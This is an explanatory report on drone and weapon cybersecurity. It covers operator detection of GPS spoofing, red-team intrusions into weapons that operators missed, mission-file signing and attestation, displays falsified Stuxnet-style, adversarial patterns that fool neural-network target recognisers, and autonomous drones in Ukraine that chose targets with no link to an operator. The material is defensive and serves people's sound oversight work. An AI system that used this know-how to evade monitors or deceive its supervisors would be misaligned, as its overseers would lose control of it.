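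*Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) analysed the order of participants' actions using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a person's unseen stages of work from their actions and estimates the chance of moving from each stage to the next. Two dominant strategies emerged, and neither was significantly better at identifying attacks. Air forces therefore have no reason yet to train every operator to follow one fixed sequence of actions, though an experiment with 36 people could have missed a modest advantage.

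### Calculating when to ask for a check

The participants checked a drone only after a warning. Elfar and colleagues wanted the system to prompt checks at well-chosen moments, even when a detector had found nothing.

Their software models a mission as a game between the drone and an adversary who pushes it off course. The drone has an estimate of its position, but only a successful check by the operator reveals its true position. The software therefore works out everywhere the drone might be after its next few moves and compares the scenery there with the scenery at the expected position. It then picks a route and a time for the check so that a drone pushed off course would be over ground that looks clearly different from the map. The route must also avoid hazards and reach the target without too long a detour.

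This requires predicting which places people will confuse. The team showed people 100 pairs of places, asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how alike each pair looked, and then trained a model on the ratings and the features of each place.

In a trial mission on a 10-by-10 grid, the longer the drone had flown without a check, the less likely the next check was to succeed, because the drone could be in many more places. The drone needed more than four successful checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target against the worst possible attack. The calculation also grows very quickly, and building the model to cover the next eight moves took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer.

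The team then tested the recommended route by showing people pictures of places where a misled drone might end up. For participants who had enough time, the pictures from the recommended route were harder to mistake for the target. Participants in a hurry showed no such difference and said they had not had time to look at both pictures. Elfar and colleagues left workload and individual skill out of the model, so it could schedule a check at the best location even when the operator is least able to do it.

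### When most warnings are false

More than half of the warnings in the Duke experiment were real, which flatters the participants' verdicts. Suppose p is the share of warnings that are real. The chance that a verdict of "hacked" is right is then:

0.78p / [0.78p + 0.16(1 − p)]

Here 0.78 is the share of real attacks that participants recognised, and 0.16 is the share of false warnings they accepted. With 8 real warnings in 15, about 85 per cent of the warnings that participants accepted would be real.

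If a detector gives 100 warnings over several months and only one is real, the operator will probably recognise the real one but will also accept about 16 of the 99 false ones. An operator who judges the vehicle to be hacked will then be right about 5 per cent of the time, despite being as skilled as before.

| Share of warnings that are real | "Hacked" verdicts that are right | "Not hacked" verdicts that are wrong |
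| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 in 15 | 85% | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.3% |

The last column changes in the opposite direction. When attacks are common, nearly a quarter of the drones the operator has cleared are under attack. When attacks are rare, the operator's all-clear is very reliable, mainly because few drones are attacked at all.

Another check helps if it is independent. A "hacked" verdict multiplies the odds of a real attack by 0.78 / 0.16, or about 4.9. If one warning in 100 is real, one operator's "hacked" verdict raises the probability of an attack from 1 to 5 per cent. A second, equally skilled person who reached the same verdict from separate evidence would raise it to 19 per cent, and a third would raise it to 54 per cent. Two people looking at the same blurred camera picture don't have separate evidence.

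Even a 5 per cent chance that a drone has been hijacked can justify sending it home, if leaving a hijacked drone in the air would be more than about 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy one. That could easily be true of an armed drone near a town, but it might not be true of an unarmed survey drone. The commander can also order something less drastic than a recall, such as withholding permission to attack while the operator looks for another landmark. A minute's delay does much less harm than a lost mission, so much weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

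These percentages assume that operators would behave the same way when attacks were rare. They would probably require stronger evidence before reporting an attack, and so give fewer false warnings but miss more attacks.

### What the announced attacks leave out

In the Duke experiment, a warning named the drone under attack 10 to 20 seconds after each attack began, so participants had to diagnose the problem but did not have to notice it. The Duke team deliberately left vigilance out. The missions could hardly have tested it anyway, because they had 15 warnings in 36 minutes, while an operator in the field might see one real attack in a career.

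The team nevertheless suspected fatigue after an 18-minute mission, because participants who had the six-drone mission first tended to count intersections more accurately. The simulated attacks were also fairly easy to see, since the drones turned sharply instead of drifting. The participants were mostly inexperienced civilians, so trained drone crews might do better, although they would also have more to lose from a needless recall. The method gives no protection if the adversary can also falsify the camera picture, and little at night or above cloud.

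### Suspicion

To notice an attack without a warning, an operator has to consider that someone might be causing the trouble on purpose. In a 2014 theory, Philip Bobko and colleagues described suspicion as a temporary state that combines uncertainty about some information, extra mental effort to explain it, and a belief that somebody may be acting maliciously. An operator who sees a drone drift and wonders about the wind is uncertain, but becomes suspicious when they start to wonder whether someone has falsified the drone's position. A suspicious person has not yet made up their mind, unlike someone who distrusts the machine.

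Hirshfield, Bobko and colleagues (2015) applied the theory to computer users in *The Role of Human Operators' Suspicion in the Detection of Cyber Attacks*. They argued that suspicion prompts people to switch from their normal working habits to the behaviour an attack requires, such as calling technical support. People who never switch will miss the attack, but they can't get any work done if they switch constantly.

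### Thirty-two officers and a Sentinel

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) tested the theory on 32 Air Force officers. The officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in eight simulated missions with the help of a "Sentinel", software that watches for attacks and alerts the operator.

The University of Virginia had been developing this kind of protection for some years. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the university and the Georgia Tech Research Institute ran flight tests of it in Georgia in December 2014, on a drone carrying out video surveillance. Kim, Horowitz and colleagues (2018) designed a version for a later drone simulation, described in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*. In this version, the Sentinel runs on a computer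 separate from the control station and looks for inconsistencies in the vehicle's control data. Because it is separate, it may detect a change that the control station's display conceals.

The missions for the ground vehicle included attacks that the Sentinel missed and alerts when there was no attack. An alert by itself did not make the officers more suspicious. Their suspicion rose when an alert and an attack came together, and also during attacks that the Sentinel missed, when they went looking for more information. They were evidently responding to the vehicle's behaviour and not just to the alert. Gay's dissertation from the same research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, suggests that an alert prompts the operator to search more widely, and that the operator becomes suspicious if the search finds something.

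Gay and colleagues judged 95.3 per cent of the officers' responses to false alerts highly desirable. The officers took longer to respond to missed attacks and disagreed more about what to do. The researchers classed 21.9 per cent of these responses as over-reliance on the system and 17.2 per cent as less desirable. The percentages fit 64 responses to false alerts and 64 to missed attacks, two of each from every officer, so the counts would be 61, 14 and 11. If the groups of 14 and 11 do not overlap, about two in five responses to missed attacks were over-reliant or less desirable.

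So a sizeable minority of officers seem to have taken the Sentinel's silence as proof that all was well, though most did not. Similarly, in the cockpit experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students missed events that their usually reliable computer aid had failed to flag. Adding a warning system can therefore make an operator worse at catching the attacks that the system misses.

### Is suspicion useful?

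Gay and colleagues found that the more suspicious the officers were, the worse and slower the joint response of officer and Sentinel was. This seems to count against the theory, in which suspicion leads to a good response.

The difficulty of the missions may explain the result more simply. Missed attacks were confusing, and a confusing mission will make people suspicious, slow and error-prone. When an alert was false, the vehicle behaved normally, so the mission was easy and gave officers little reason for suspicion. Suspicion could therefore accompany poor performance across the eight missions without causing it. It might even have helped within the difficult missions, but showing that would require comparing more and less suspicious officers facing the same attack.

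The paper and the dissertation also seem to conflict on how suspicion affects response speed. The paper links suspicion to slower responses, but Gay's dissertation reports a significant negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means that suspicious officers responded faster. The two would agree if Gay had scored quick responses higher than slow ones. Training depends on which is right, because officers who act too hastily when suspicious need to learn to check first, while officers who hesitate need a shorter list of things to check. In the missed attacks the paper describes, officers searched for longer and responded later, which makes hesitation the more likely problem, but the question remains open.

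### Putting the two experiments together

The two experiments cover different parts of the problem:

| | The vehicle is under attack | The vehicle is working normally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Duke: 78% recognised | Duke: 84% dismissed. Virginia: 95.3% of responses highly desirable |
| No warning | Virginia: 21.9% of responses over-reliant, 17.2% less desirable | Neither experiment reports a comparable figure |

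The two experiments scored people differently, so the officers' 95.3 per cent does not prove that they were better than the Duke participants at dismissing false warnings. Duke participants had to say whether an attack was happening, and their answer was either right or wrong. The Virginia researchers graded what the officers decided to do, and a cautious decision can be good even if the officer is unsure about the cause. The vehicles, tasks and people also differed.

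The empty cell in the bottom row is an important gap because it covers the conditions of nearly all of a real watch. The experiments do not show how often an operator would wrongly suspect a healthy drone during hours without a warning. The Duke false-alarm rate of 16 per cent comes from people who had just read that the drone might be under attack.

*An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* reports an experiment in which crews flew simulated drones with a software agent as a crew member. These crews also recovered better from explicit automation failures than from strange behaviour by the agent. This may be because the strange behaviour took longer to identify and people trusted the agent too much.

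### Student pilots who blamed their instruments

*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer experiment, in which no alarms sounded. Thirty student pilots from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida flew three simulated flights in a small Cessna. On one flight, false guidance led towards the wrong airport, although a separate map display still showed the aircraft's true track. On another, it led towards the wrong one of two parallel runways in poor visibility. On the last, the speed display fell to zero soon after take-off.

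The pilots responded to the anomaly after 46.7 seconds on average, but all of them seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Some then created danger by following the wrong procedure, for example by diving steeply to regain speed they had never lost. The more experienced pilots had fewer failures and were more willing to call someone on the radio when unsure.

Durieux and colleagues also report that experience made pilots significantly faster, with average times of 52 seconds for beginners, 47 for licensed private pilots and 42 for commercial pilots and instructors. But their test doesn't support this claim. The published F statistic, 221.90, is exactly the result of comparing the three average times with 1, 2 and 3, the labels of the experience levels. It shows only that the times were larger than the labels. Experience may well have helped, but a valid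 test would have to compare the individual pilots' times.

The pilots' diagnosis was also reasonable in the two flights with falsified airspeed. A real aircraft measures airspeed from air pressure, not GPS, so a pilot who sees a wrong reading has good reason to suspect the instrument rather than GPS spoofing. The flight to the wrong airport is the fairer test, because pilots could find the true track by comparing the two displays, just as operators at Duke could check the camera picture.

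An operator supervising six drones who mistakes an attack for a broken sensor in one of them will recall that drone and carry on. False signals may be affecting all six, but the operator has no reason to check the other five, because a broken sensor would affect only one drone. Durieux and colleagues saw signs that pilots looked for evidence to confirm their first explanation, and that experienced pilots did so as much as beginners. They treat this as tentative because only one analyst assessed it.

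### Training

Most of these researchers recommend training. Alshammari (2019), in *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, concludes that Air Force operators need training to detect and respond to attacks. Kim and colleagues report that operators without special preparation cannot respond in time or choose reliably between ways of recovering, even after the system has detected the attack. Such operators do not know what attacks can do, how well each recovery option works or how the attacker might react to it.

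None of these studies compared a trained group with an untrained one, so we can only guess how much training would help. The Duke participants knew that GPS attacks were possible and had a specific way to check for them, and they did well with very little practice. The student pilots in the Embry-Riddle study had far more experience in their own job but did not think of spoofing. When the officers in Gay's study became suspicious, they searched for more information and still disagreed about what to do. Teaching operators a short routine therefore seems more useful than telling them in general terms to be suspicious. They would find a landmark, compare it with the map, hold fire if the two differ, and then check the other drones.

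Exercises should also include many false warnings and long periods without an attack. Otherwise operators who practise on missions like Duke's, where most warnings are real, will learn to trust warnings that are much less reliable in service. But if only one warning in 100 is real, an exercise has to be very long to give operators much practice at recognising an attack. Instructors could teach the check in sessions full of attacks and use realistic odds in longer rehearsals, provided they tell trainees about the difference.

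### Designing the warning

The simplest improvement is to show the operator the evidence for a warning. For example, a message that drone four "may be hacked" could open the camera picture next to the matching piece of map, so the operator can compare them without first having to find out what prompted the warning. The message should also state how often such warnings have been right. Kim and colleagues planned to test something similar in some of their simulated missions, where the Sentinel would report how many earlier attacks of the same kind there had been. For some recovery options, it would also estimate how long they would take and how much of the system they would restore, with a margin of error.

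Their plan used 12 missions, three for each combination of attack or no attack with alert or no alert, which would have filled the empty space in the table above. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), from the Pentagon-sponsored research centre SERC, describes the resulting simulation with pilots from the Air Force Institute of Technology. The team expected a pilot and a Sentinel together to choose better remedies than either could alone. It also hoped that practice would teach pilots to stay suitably suspicious when no alert had come. Those were hypotheses, and the over-reliance in the earlier experiment is a reason to doubt that pilots will stay suspicious through months with no attacks and no alerts.

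Scheduled checks would depend less on the operator's state of mind. The station could prompt operators to compare camera and map every half hour for each drone, at the places where Elfar and colleagues' method predicts the clearest answer. For six drones over a four-hour watch, that makes 48 checks. If operators were wrong about healthy drones as often as the Duke participants were, they would raise about eight false alarms. They might raise fewer without a warning to make them suspect an attack, but a commander who recalled a drone every time would soon have few left in the air. Holding fire and repeating the check over a different landmark would be much less disruptive.

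## Altered mission files and the US tests of weapon cybersecurity

Comparing a drone's camera picture with a map can show that the drone's reported position is wrong, but it cannot reveal an altered mission file, because the drone is flying exactly where the file sent it. Pentagon test teams have often gained the kind of access needed to alter such a file, and many of the operators did not notice.

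*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, collects the test teams' results for weapons that the Pentagon tested during development between 2012 and 2017. It reports mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all of them. Using fairly simple tools, test teams took partial or full control of weapons, in one case within a day. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched what the operators were seeing and disrupted the system to see how they would respond. Several teams were able to copy, change or delete data.

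GAO did not name the weapons, and it cautioned that their makers might since have fixed the weaknesses. Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would. The test organisations replied that an enemy can spend months or years on a target, whereas one team had only 41 hours. Their reply is convincing if the enemy is a rival state, but less so if it is a militia with few specialists.

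### Why operators missed the intrusions

One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected. Another did not try to hide and still went unnoticed. In several tests the system's logs recorded the intrusion, but the operators did not read them, and one system had no procedure for reading them.

In other tests, the operators saw the evidence but thought it was routine. When a team forced one system to restart, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's software correctly detected the intrusion, but the warning light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

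The operators who ignored the crash reasonably assumed it was not an attack. Suppose a control station crashes by itself once a day and an intruder crashes it once a year. Only one crash in 366 is then an attack, so an operator who ignores every crash is right 99.7 per cent of the time. If engineers cut the ordinary crashes to one a year, half of all crashes would be attacks, and every crash would be worth investigating. Making a weapon more reliable therefore also makes attacks easier to notice.

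Operators could not always deal with an intrusion they had noticed. In one test, they spotted the intruders and tried to block them, but the test team easily got around the block. In another, they needed outside help to restore the system.

### The tests since 2018

The Pentagon now requires cyber tests during the development of all its systems, including prototypes, according to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, by the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. But the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges whether weapons work in combat conditions, reported that in the 2023 financial year relatively simple attacks by radio were still causing critical disruptions to missions.

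DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 12 systems assessed for survivability, of which six passed, two passed in part and four failed. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason the other six fell short. The 50 per cent pass rate is an encouraging rise from 30 per cent over the previous nine years, but the sample is so small that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 79 per cent. Reliability looks worse, with only 3 of 13 systems fully suitable for service. Problems with the other ten included unreliable hardware and software, which get operators used to crashes that are not caused by attacks.

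Crews seem to be noticing more cyberattacks. Navy crews reported more incidents when friendly "red teams" attacked their ships during exercises. DOT&E credits a specialist cyber defence team on board and responses that the crew had agreed beforehand, but it gives no numbers. A truck with one operator has no room for such a team. Red teams also found it harder to get into networks and stay there. Defences may have improved, but DOT&E also says the red teams need more resources, so the attackers may have been too weak.

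The Pentagon has meanwhile reduced its capacity to oversee weapons tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 posts, and that some of the remaining staff now oversee weapons outside their expertise. Staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests.

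GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the programme to fit new engines to B-52 bombers plans two key cyber tests after production starts, when weaknesses are harder to fix. The Pentagon has not yet written weapon-specific guidance on "zero trust", a design in which a system checks every request instead of trusting any device already on its network. A drone that used this design for its mission files would check each file, even one from the usual computer.

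### A correct flight to the wrong place

Damage to a drone's engine or autopilot usually produces symptoms, such as a wobble, a warning or a delay. An altered mission file may not produce any, because the control station may be checking the flight against the same altered file.

The US Navy's LRASM anti-ship missile depends heavily on the data its crew loads before launch. An aircraft releases it far from the target, and it flies by GPS to a preset point before using its own sensors to find a ship. That point limits which ships it can find. The missile also carries a library of target descriptions, which needs as much protection as the route. In its 2026 report, DOT&E could not yet say how well the missile would survive cyberattack because the Navy had not finished the tests.

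A wrong coordinate can do this damage even without an enemy's involvement. In December 2001 a US air controller in Afghanistan changed the battery of a GPS receiver while calling in an air strike. The receiver restarted and displayed its own position instead of the target's. The bomb flew accurately to those coordinates and killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

### Following one file from planning to impact

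Suppose the commander orders drone four to search a square 2 kilometres on each side, centred on latitude 34.2150 degrees north. Between the planner and the drone, two digits change places and the latitude becomes 34.2510, which moves the square 4 kilometres north into the next valley.

Target coordinates pass through many people and systems before they reach a weapon. The US military's Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine calculates precise target coordinates from images. It belongs to a family of planning tools with more than 18,000 user accounts, according to DOT&E. Most of those users will never write a mission file, but with so many accounts, a mistake can start far from the weapon.

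**Signing and loading.** When the planner finishes the mission file, a computer calculates its hash, or fingerprint, which is a number derived from everything in the file. A simplified version multiplies each digit by its position and adds the results. For 342150, that gives 3 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 25 + 0 = 46. Swapping the 1 and the 5 gives 342510, whose result is 42, so the change is detectable. Adding the digits without multiplying them would give 15 both times and miss the change.

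Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one digit of the file changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

However, anyone who could change the file could also calculate a new fingerprint for it. The planner therefore signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The drone holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. When the file is loaded, the drone calculates its fingerprint and checks it against the signature. The swapped digits have changed the fingerprint, so the check fails and the drone rejects the file. The signed file should also name the drone and the mission and carry an expiry time. Otherwise the drone would accept last week's file, because its signature is still valid.

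If the planner mistypes a coordinate and then signs the mission file, the signature is still valid. A read-back is meant to catch this kind of error. The drone sends back the route, area, time limits, target types and abort rules it has stored, and a second person compares them with the commander's order. That person must use the order itself, because the planner's screen will show the same mistake. Drawing the area on a map also helps, since a square in the wrong valley is much easier to spot than two swapped digits.

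The drone's software carries out these steps, so the station needs evidence that nobody has replaced it. In a process called attestation, a protected chip on the drone records a fingerprint of each program as it starts. The station sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the number together with the fingerprints and sends them back. The station then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot pass the check by replaying an earlier answer.

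Approved software can still have security flaws. Officials on one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but that fully testing an update could take months. Until the update was installed, attestation would correctly confirm that the weapon was running its approved software, even though that software had a known flaw.

A small, separate program on the drone can enforce the mission's outer limits during flight and abort the mission if the drone is about to cross them. The commander should supply these limits in a separate signed file, because someone who could alter both the route and the limits would defeat the check. If the authorised area ends 1 kilometre beyond the original square, drone four will turn back long before it reaches the next valley.

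The monitor has to act early because a fixed-wing drone cannot stop. At 40 metres a second, with a 30-degree bank, a drone heading straight for the boundary travels about 280 metres farther before it has turned parallel to it. If the monitor and autopilot take 3 seconds to react, that adds 120 metres, so the monitor must order the turn about 400 metres inside the boundary. If the authorised area were no larger than the search square, a 400-metre margin on every side would leave only 36 per cent of the square to search. Commanders will therefore be tempted to authorise a larger area, which means the monitor will catch fewer errors.

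During the flight, the drone sends its position, the time and the fingerprint of its current file, and the station compares them with a protected copy of the plan. At 40 metres a second, a drone that reports every five minutes covers 12 kilometres between reports. Reporting every 30 seconds cuts that to 1.2 kilometres but gives the enemy more transmissions to detect. Just before an attack, the drone can check again that its file is unchanged, its time has not run out and the target is inside the limits.

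Each check has its own way of failing:

| What has gone wrong | Check that should catch it | How it could still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits change after signing | Signature | Staff override the rejection to launch on time |
| The planner types the wrong digits | Read-back | The order contains the same mistake |
| Someone replaces the drone's software | Attestation | The change happens after start-up |
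| A wrong area passes every check before launch | Limit monitor | The wrong area is inside the limits |
| The drone leaves its planned route | Scheduled reports | False navigation signals make its reported position look right |

### The helicopter that kept flying

An intruder who controlled a drone's main computer might be able to switch off most of these checks. In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether engineers could build vehicle software that would withstand such an intruder. The engineers used mathematical proof, which covers every situation a program might meet, as long as the proof's assumptions hold, whereas an ordinary test tries only some of them.

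One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its new software relied on seL4, a kernel, or core program that controls what a computer's other programs can access. The developers of seL4 had proved that its code meets its specification, which includes keeping programs isolated from one another.

At the start of HACMS, a red team could take over the vehicles fairly easily. In 2015, testers attacked the improved helicopter again. They started with control of one of its onboard programs but could not reach the flight controls from there. In February 2017, the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and an infected USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its flight without the onboard safety pilot touching the controls.

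The proof is better evidence than an ordinary test in which the attackers fail, because it does not depend on how inventive they were. But it covers only the kernel, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as its makers describe. HACMS also protected the helicopter's flight better than it protected the operator's ability to supervise it. The camera software was hostile, so its pictures could have misled an operator looking for landmarks even while the helicopter flew safely. A verified kernel also would not detect a wrong coordinate in a correctly formatted mission file.

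DARPA's later Cyber Assured Systems Engineering programme came closer to that problem. A team led by Collins Aerospace took the planning software of a surveillance drone and added a filter for malformed messages, a monitor that compared flight plans with permitted areas, and attestation of the ground station. A newer programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary engineers keep proofs up to date. A proof applies only to the version of the software that its authors examined, and specialists have usually had to repair it after a change.

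### Genuine files with the wrong contents

A signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are right. In May 1999, US bombers attacked what their crews believed was a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade. The bombs hit the assigned coordinates, which could have carried a valid signature, but the building was the Chinese embassy, and three people died. CIA officers had located the agency by a faulty method. Reviewers then checked the target against several databases, but none showed the embassy's correct address. An intelligence officer who doubted the location raised it with colleagues, but the warning did not stop the strike.

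Insiders are harder to stop, because an authorised planner can sign a harmful file. In one test that GAO reviewed, a weapon was secure against remote intruders but not against insiders or people with physical access. DOT&E sent teams to test the physical security of military sites nine times in the 2025 financial year. The teams found weaknesses at several sites that would have let an intruder reach the computers.

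Requiring two signatures makes it harder for one person to act alone, but it helps much less if both people sign whatever the same planning computer shows them. The second signer should receive the order by a different route and read the drone's copy of the mission file on a different device.

### When the screen shows the right file

The read-back works only if the screen shows what is actually stored on the drone. One test team gained control of the operators' terminals, and an intruder who did the same could, in principle, show the second person the correct latitude while the drone held the wrong one.

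In a similar case, the Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while the control room received recordings of normal readings. Even fully attentive operators could not have detected the damage from their screens. International inspectors, who were looking at the machines rather than the screens, noticed that the plant was removing an unusually large number of centrifuges.

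For a drone, the equivalent is a simple handheld reader that plugs directly into the aircraft, checks the signature itself and displays the area. The reader should never connect to the station's network. The planner can also read out the first eight characters of the file's fingerprint by telephone so that they can be checked against the reader. The chance of two different files sharing those characters by accident is about one in 4.3 billion. To guard against deliberate forgery, the reader should compare the whole fingerprint.

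### When the target recogniser is wrong

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong vehicle even when its mission file is correct, its software is approved and it is operating inside the right area. Many of these weapons identify targets with a neural network trained on pictures. Wilson and Donnelly's *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* describes how patterns on a vehicle can lead such a network to overlook a tank or mistake it for something civilian. Decoys can have the opposite effect, leading the network to identify a target where there is none. Neither deception alters the weapon's files or software, so their fingerprints stay the same and attestation finds nothing wrong.

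A second sensor of a different kind can help, since paint that fools a camera may not change a vehicle's heat or radar signature. As with navigation sensors, the benefit shrinks if the software blends the readings instead of showing the operator that they conflict.

Someone could alter the confidence level at which the recogniser attacks. Lowering it from 95 to 59 per cent would make the recogniser accept many more doubtful targets, even though the coordinates were unchanged. The read-back should therefore include this setting. Before launch, crews can also test the loaded recogniser on 20 stored pictures, including tractors, ambulances and decoys. If it gets them all right, the crew can rule out a gross change, but even with an error rate of 14 per cent it would get a perfect score about one time in 20.

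Attestation is harder for systems that learn. The AI agents that Richard and colleagues examined change their behaviour through stored memory while the software version stays the same. Attestation can compare a fixed program with an approved fingerprint, but a memory that is supposed to change has no single correct fingerprint.

### What a commander can check

A commander can find out whether these protections work without understanding cryptography. The simplest way is to have the crew of a training drone change one digit in a signed file and try to load it. They can then load a valid file whose route crosses the authorised boundary and see whether the drone turns back in time. If the drone accepts the altered file or crosses the boundary, the commander has learned more than any list of security features would have revealed. Many of the officials GAO interviewed in 2018 were confident in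 their weapons because of such lists, although some of those weapons had never had a cyber test.

Before a real mission, the commander can write the area, time limits and permitted targets on paper and keep it away from the planning computer. Someone who did not plan the mission then reads the drone's copy aloud from the handheld reader while the commander follows on a printed map. For six drones, this might take a quarter of an hour. There is time for this when a mission is planned well ahead, but not when it has to launch in five minutes, so files for urgent missions need checking in advance.

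The commander should also ask how often the station crashes and what the crew does when it happens. It is worrying if the crew treats crashes as normal. The test team's forced restart passed for an ordinary fault. A crew might have caught the team by recording every unexplained restart and withholding permission to attack until it had read the files back again.

Finally, the commander can ask when a red team last attacked this type of weapon, whether the operators noticed, and which weaknesses remain. GAO found that one programme had corrected only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier test. In 2025 the Pentagon was developing "warfighter scorecards" to show military commands where their weapons are vulnerable, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A commander who receives one should check its date and the software version tested, because a good score may no longer hold after an update.

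## Drones that attack after losing contact: Ukraine in 2026

A correct mission file matters most when the data link is gone, because the operator can neither see the drone nor stop it. Two reports from Ukraine in 2026 describe drones that chose what to attack without any link. In both cases, the people who launched the drones apparently gave up the link on purpose, and neither report describes a link lost to jamming.

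### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told journalists that ten quadcopters had found and killed Russian soldiers in a test with nobody in control. The test took place near the front-line town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

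The drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched a set stretch of the front and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. Operators later flew piloted drones over the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

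The drones flew in a mode that gave operators no video and no way to intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all". Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes the drones as cut off from their link, which could be misread as meaning that the enemy had jammed them.

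The evidence is thin because it comes from one man in the drone industry and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The piloted drones could show that a truck was burnt out but not what had hit it, and on an active front something else could have. Ten drones reportedly hit only one truck and a few soldiers, so some probably missed, crashed or found nothing, but no recording exists to show which.

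Kokhanovskyy says the test was a single experiment, because Ukraine's defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"* also cites practical reasons, namely the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians and the very complicated planning such a mission needs. But the ban may have exceptions. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

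### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of plywood, foam and aluminium tubes. The New York Times later investigated the strike, and most other accounts draw on its findings.

Outlook India reports that operators directed the drone to the petrol station and that software then chose the object to hit. Homeland Security Newswire emphasises that the drone had no antenna, which led Ukrainian air-defence commanders to conclude that it was fully autonomous. These accounts differ less than they seem to. La Tercera's *Guerra autónoma* explains that people programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that it picked its exact target only when it got close. If so, a person chose the petrol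 station, but nobody was in the loop during the flight.

Investigators found cameras, a small Nvidia computer and no antennas in the Molniyas that struck the city. The computer's unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. It is less clear how much of this came from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza attributes the unencrypted computer to that drone, but The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says the computers came from the wreckage of others. Reporters saw two unexploded drones, and the newspaper published no picture of the fatal one.

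| Claim | Evidence | How far it goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody was steering the drone | No antennas, and no radio signals from its group of about six | Strong, if the Ukrainian account is accurate |
| Drones of this kind can choose their own targets | Camera, computer and target code | Fairly strong, but it depends on how Ukrainian experts read the code |
| This drone was aiming at propane tanks | The code, and the choice of a petrol station | Weaker, because the drone hit a wall before reaching any tank |

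The drone's code suggests that it chose a target. A missing antenna alone would not show this because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without one could be following a preprogrammed route, as the early Shaheds did. Russia has not confirmed any of this.

The strike is also poor evidence that a machine departed from its instructions. Rzeczpospolita, citing local services, lists petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks among the targets in Zaporizhzhia, so the software seems to have worked as its operators intended until it failed to get round a building. A pilot watching the video might have called off the attack on seeing people there, or might have steered round the building and hit the tanks.

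Such drones soon became common. On 1 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser who tracks Russian drones, reported a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, and called it a "bad sign", according to UNIAN's *Плохой знак*. By 29 October he was counting dozens of attacks a day on the Zaporizhzhia front, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Флеш*. His count covers Molniyas that use AI to navigate or find targets, so some of them may not choose their own targets.

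### Why jamming moves the choice on board

A pilot who flies an attack drone by video needs the link most in the last few seconds, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. Both armies first dealt with this by adding software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen, so the drone can still hit it after losing the link. But if the jamming starts before the pilot can see a target, the software has nothing to lock on to. The force then has to abandon the attack, find another kind of link or let the software choose the target.

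Jamming satellite signals does not necessarily stop a drone that selects its own targets. Beskrestnov told Novyny.LIVE that these drones navigate by camera and can follow lit roads at night.

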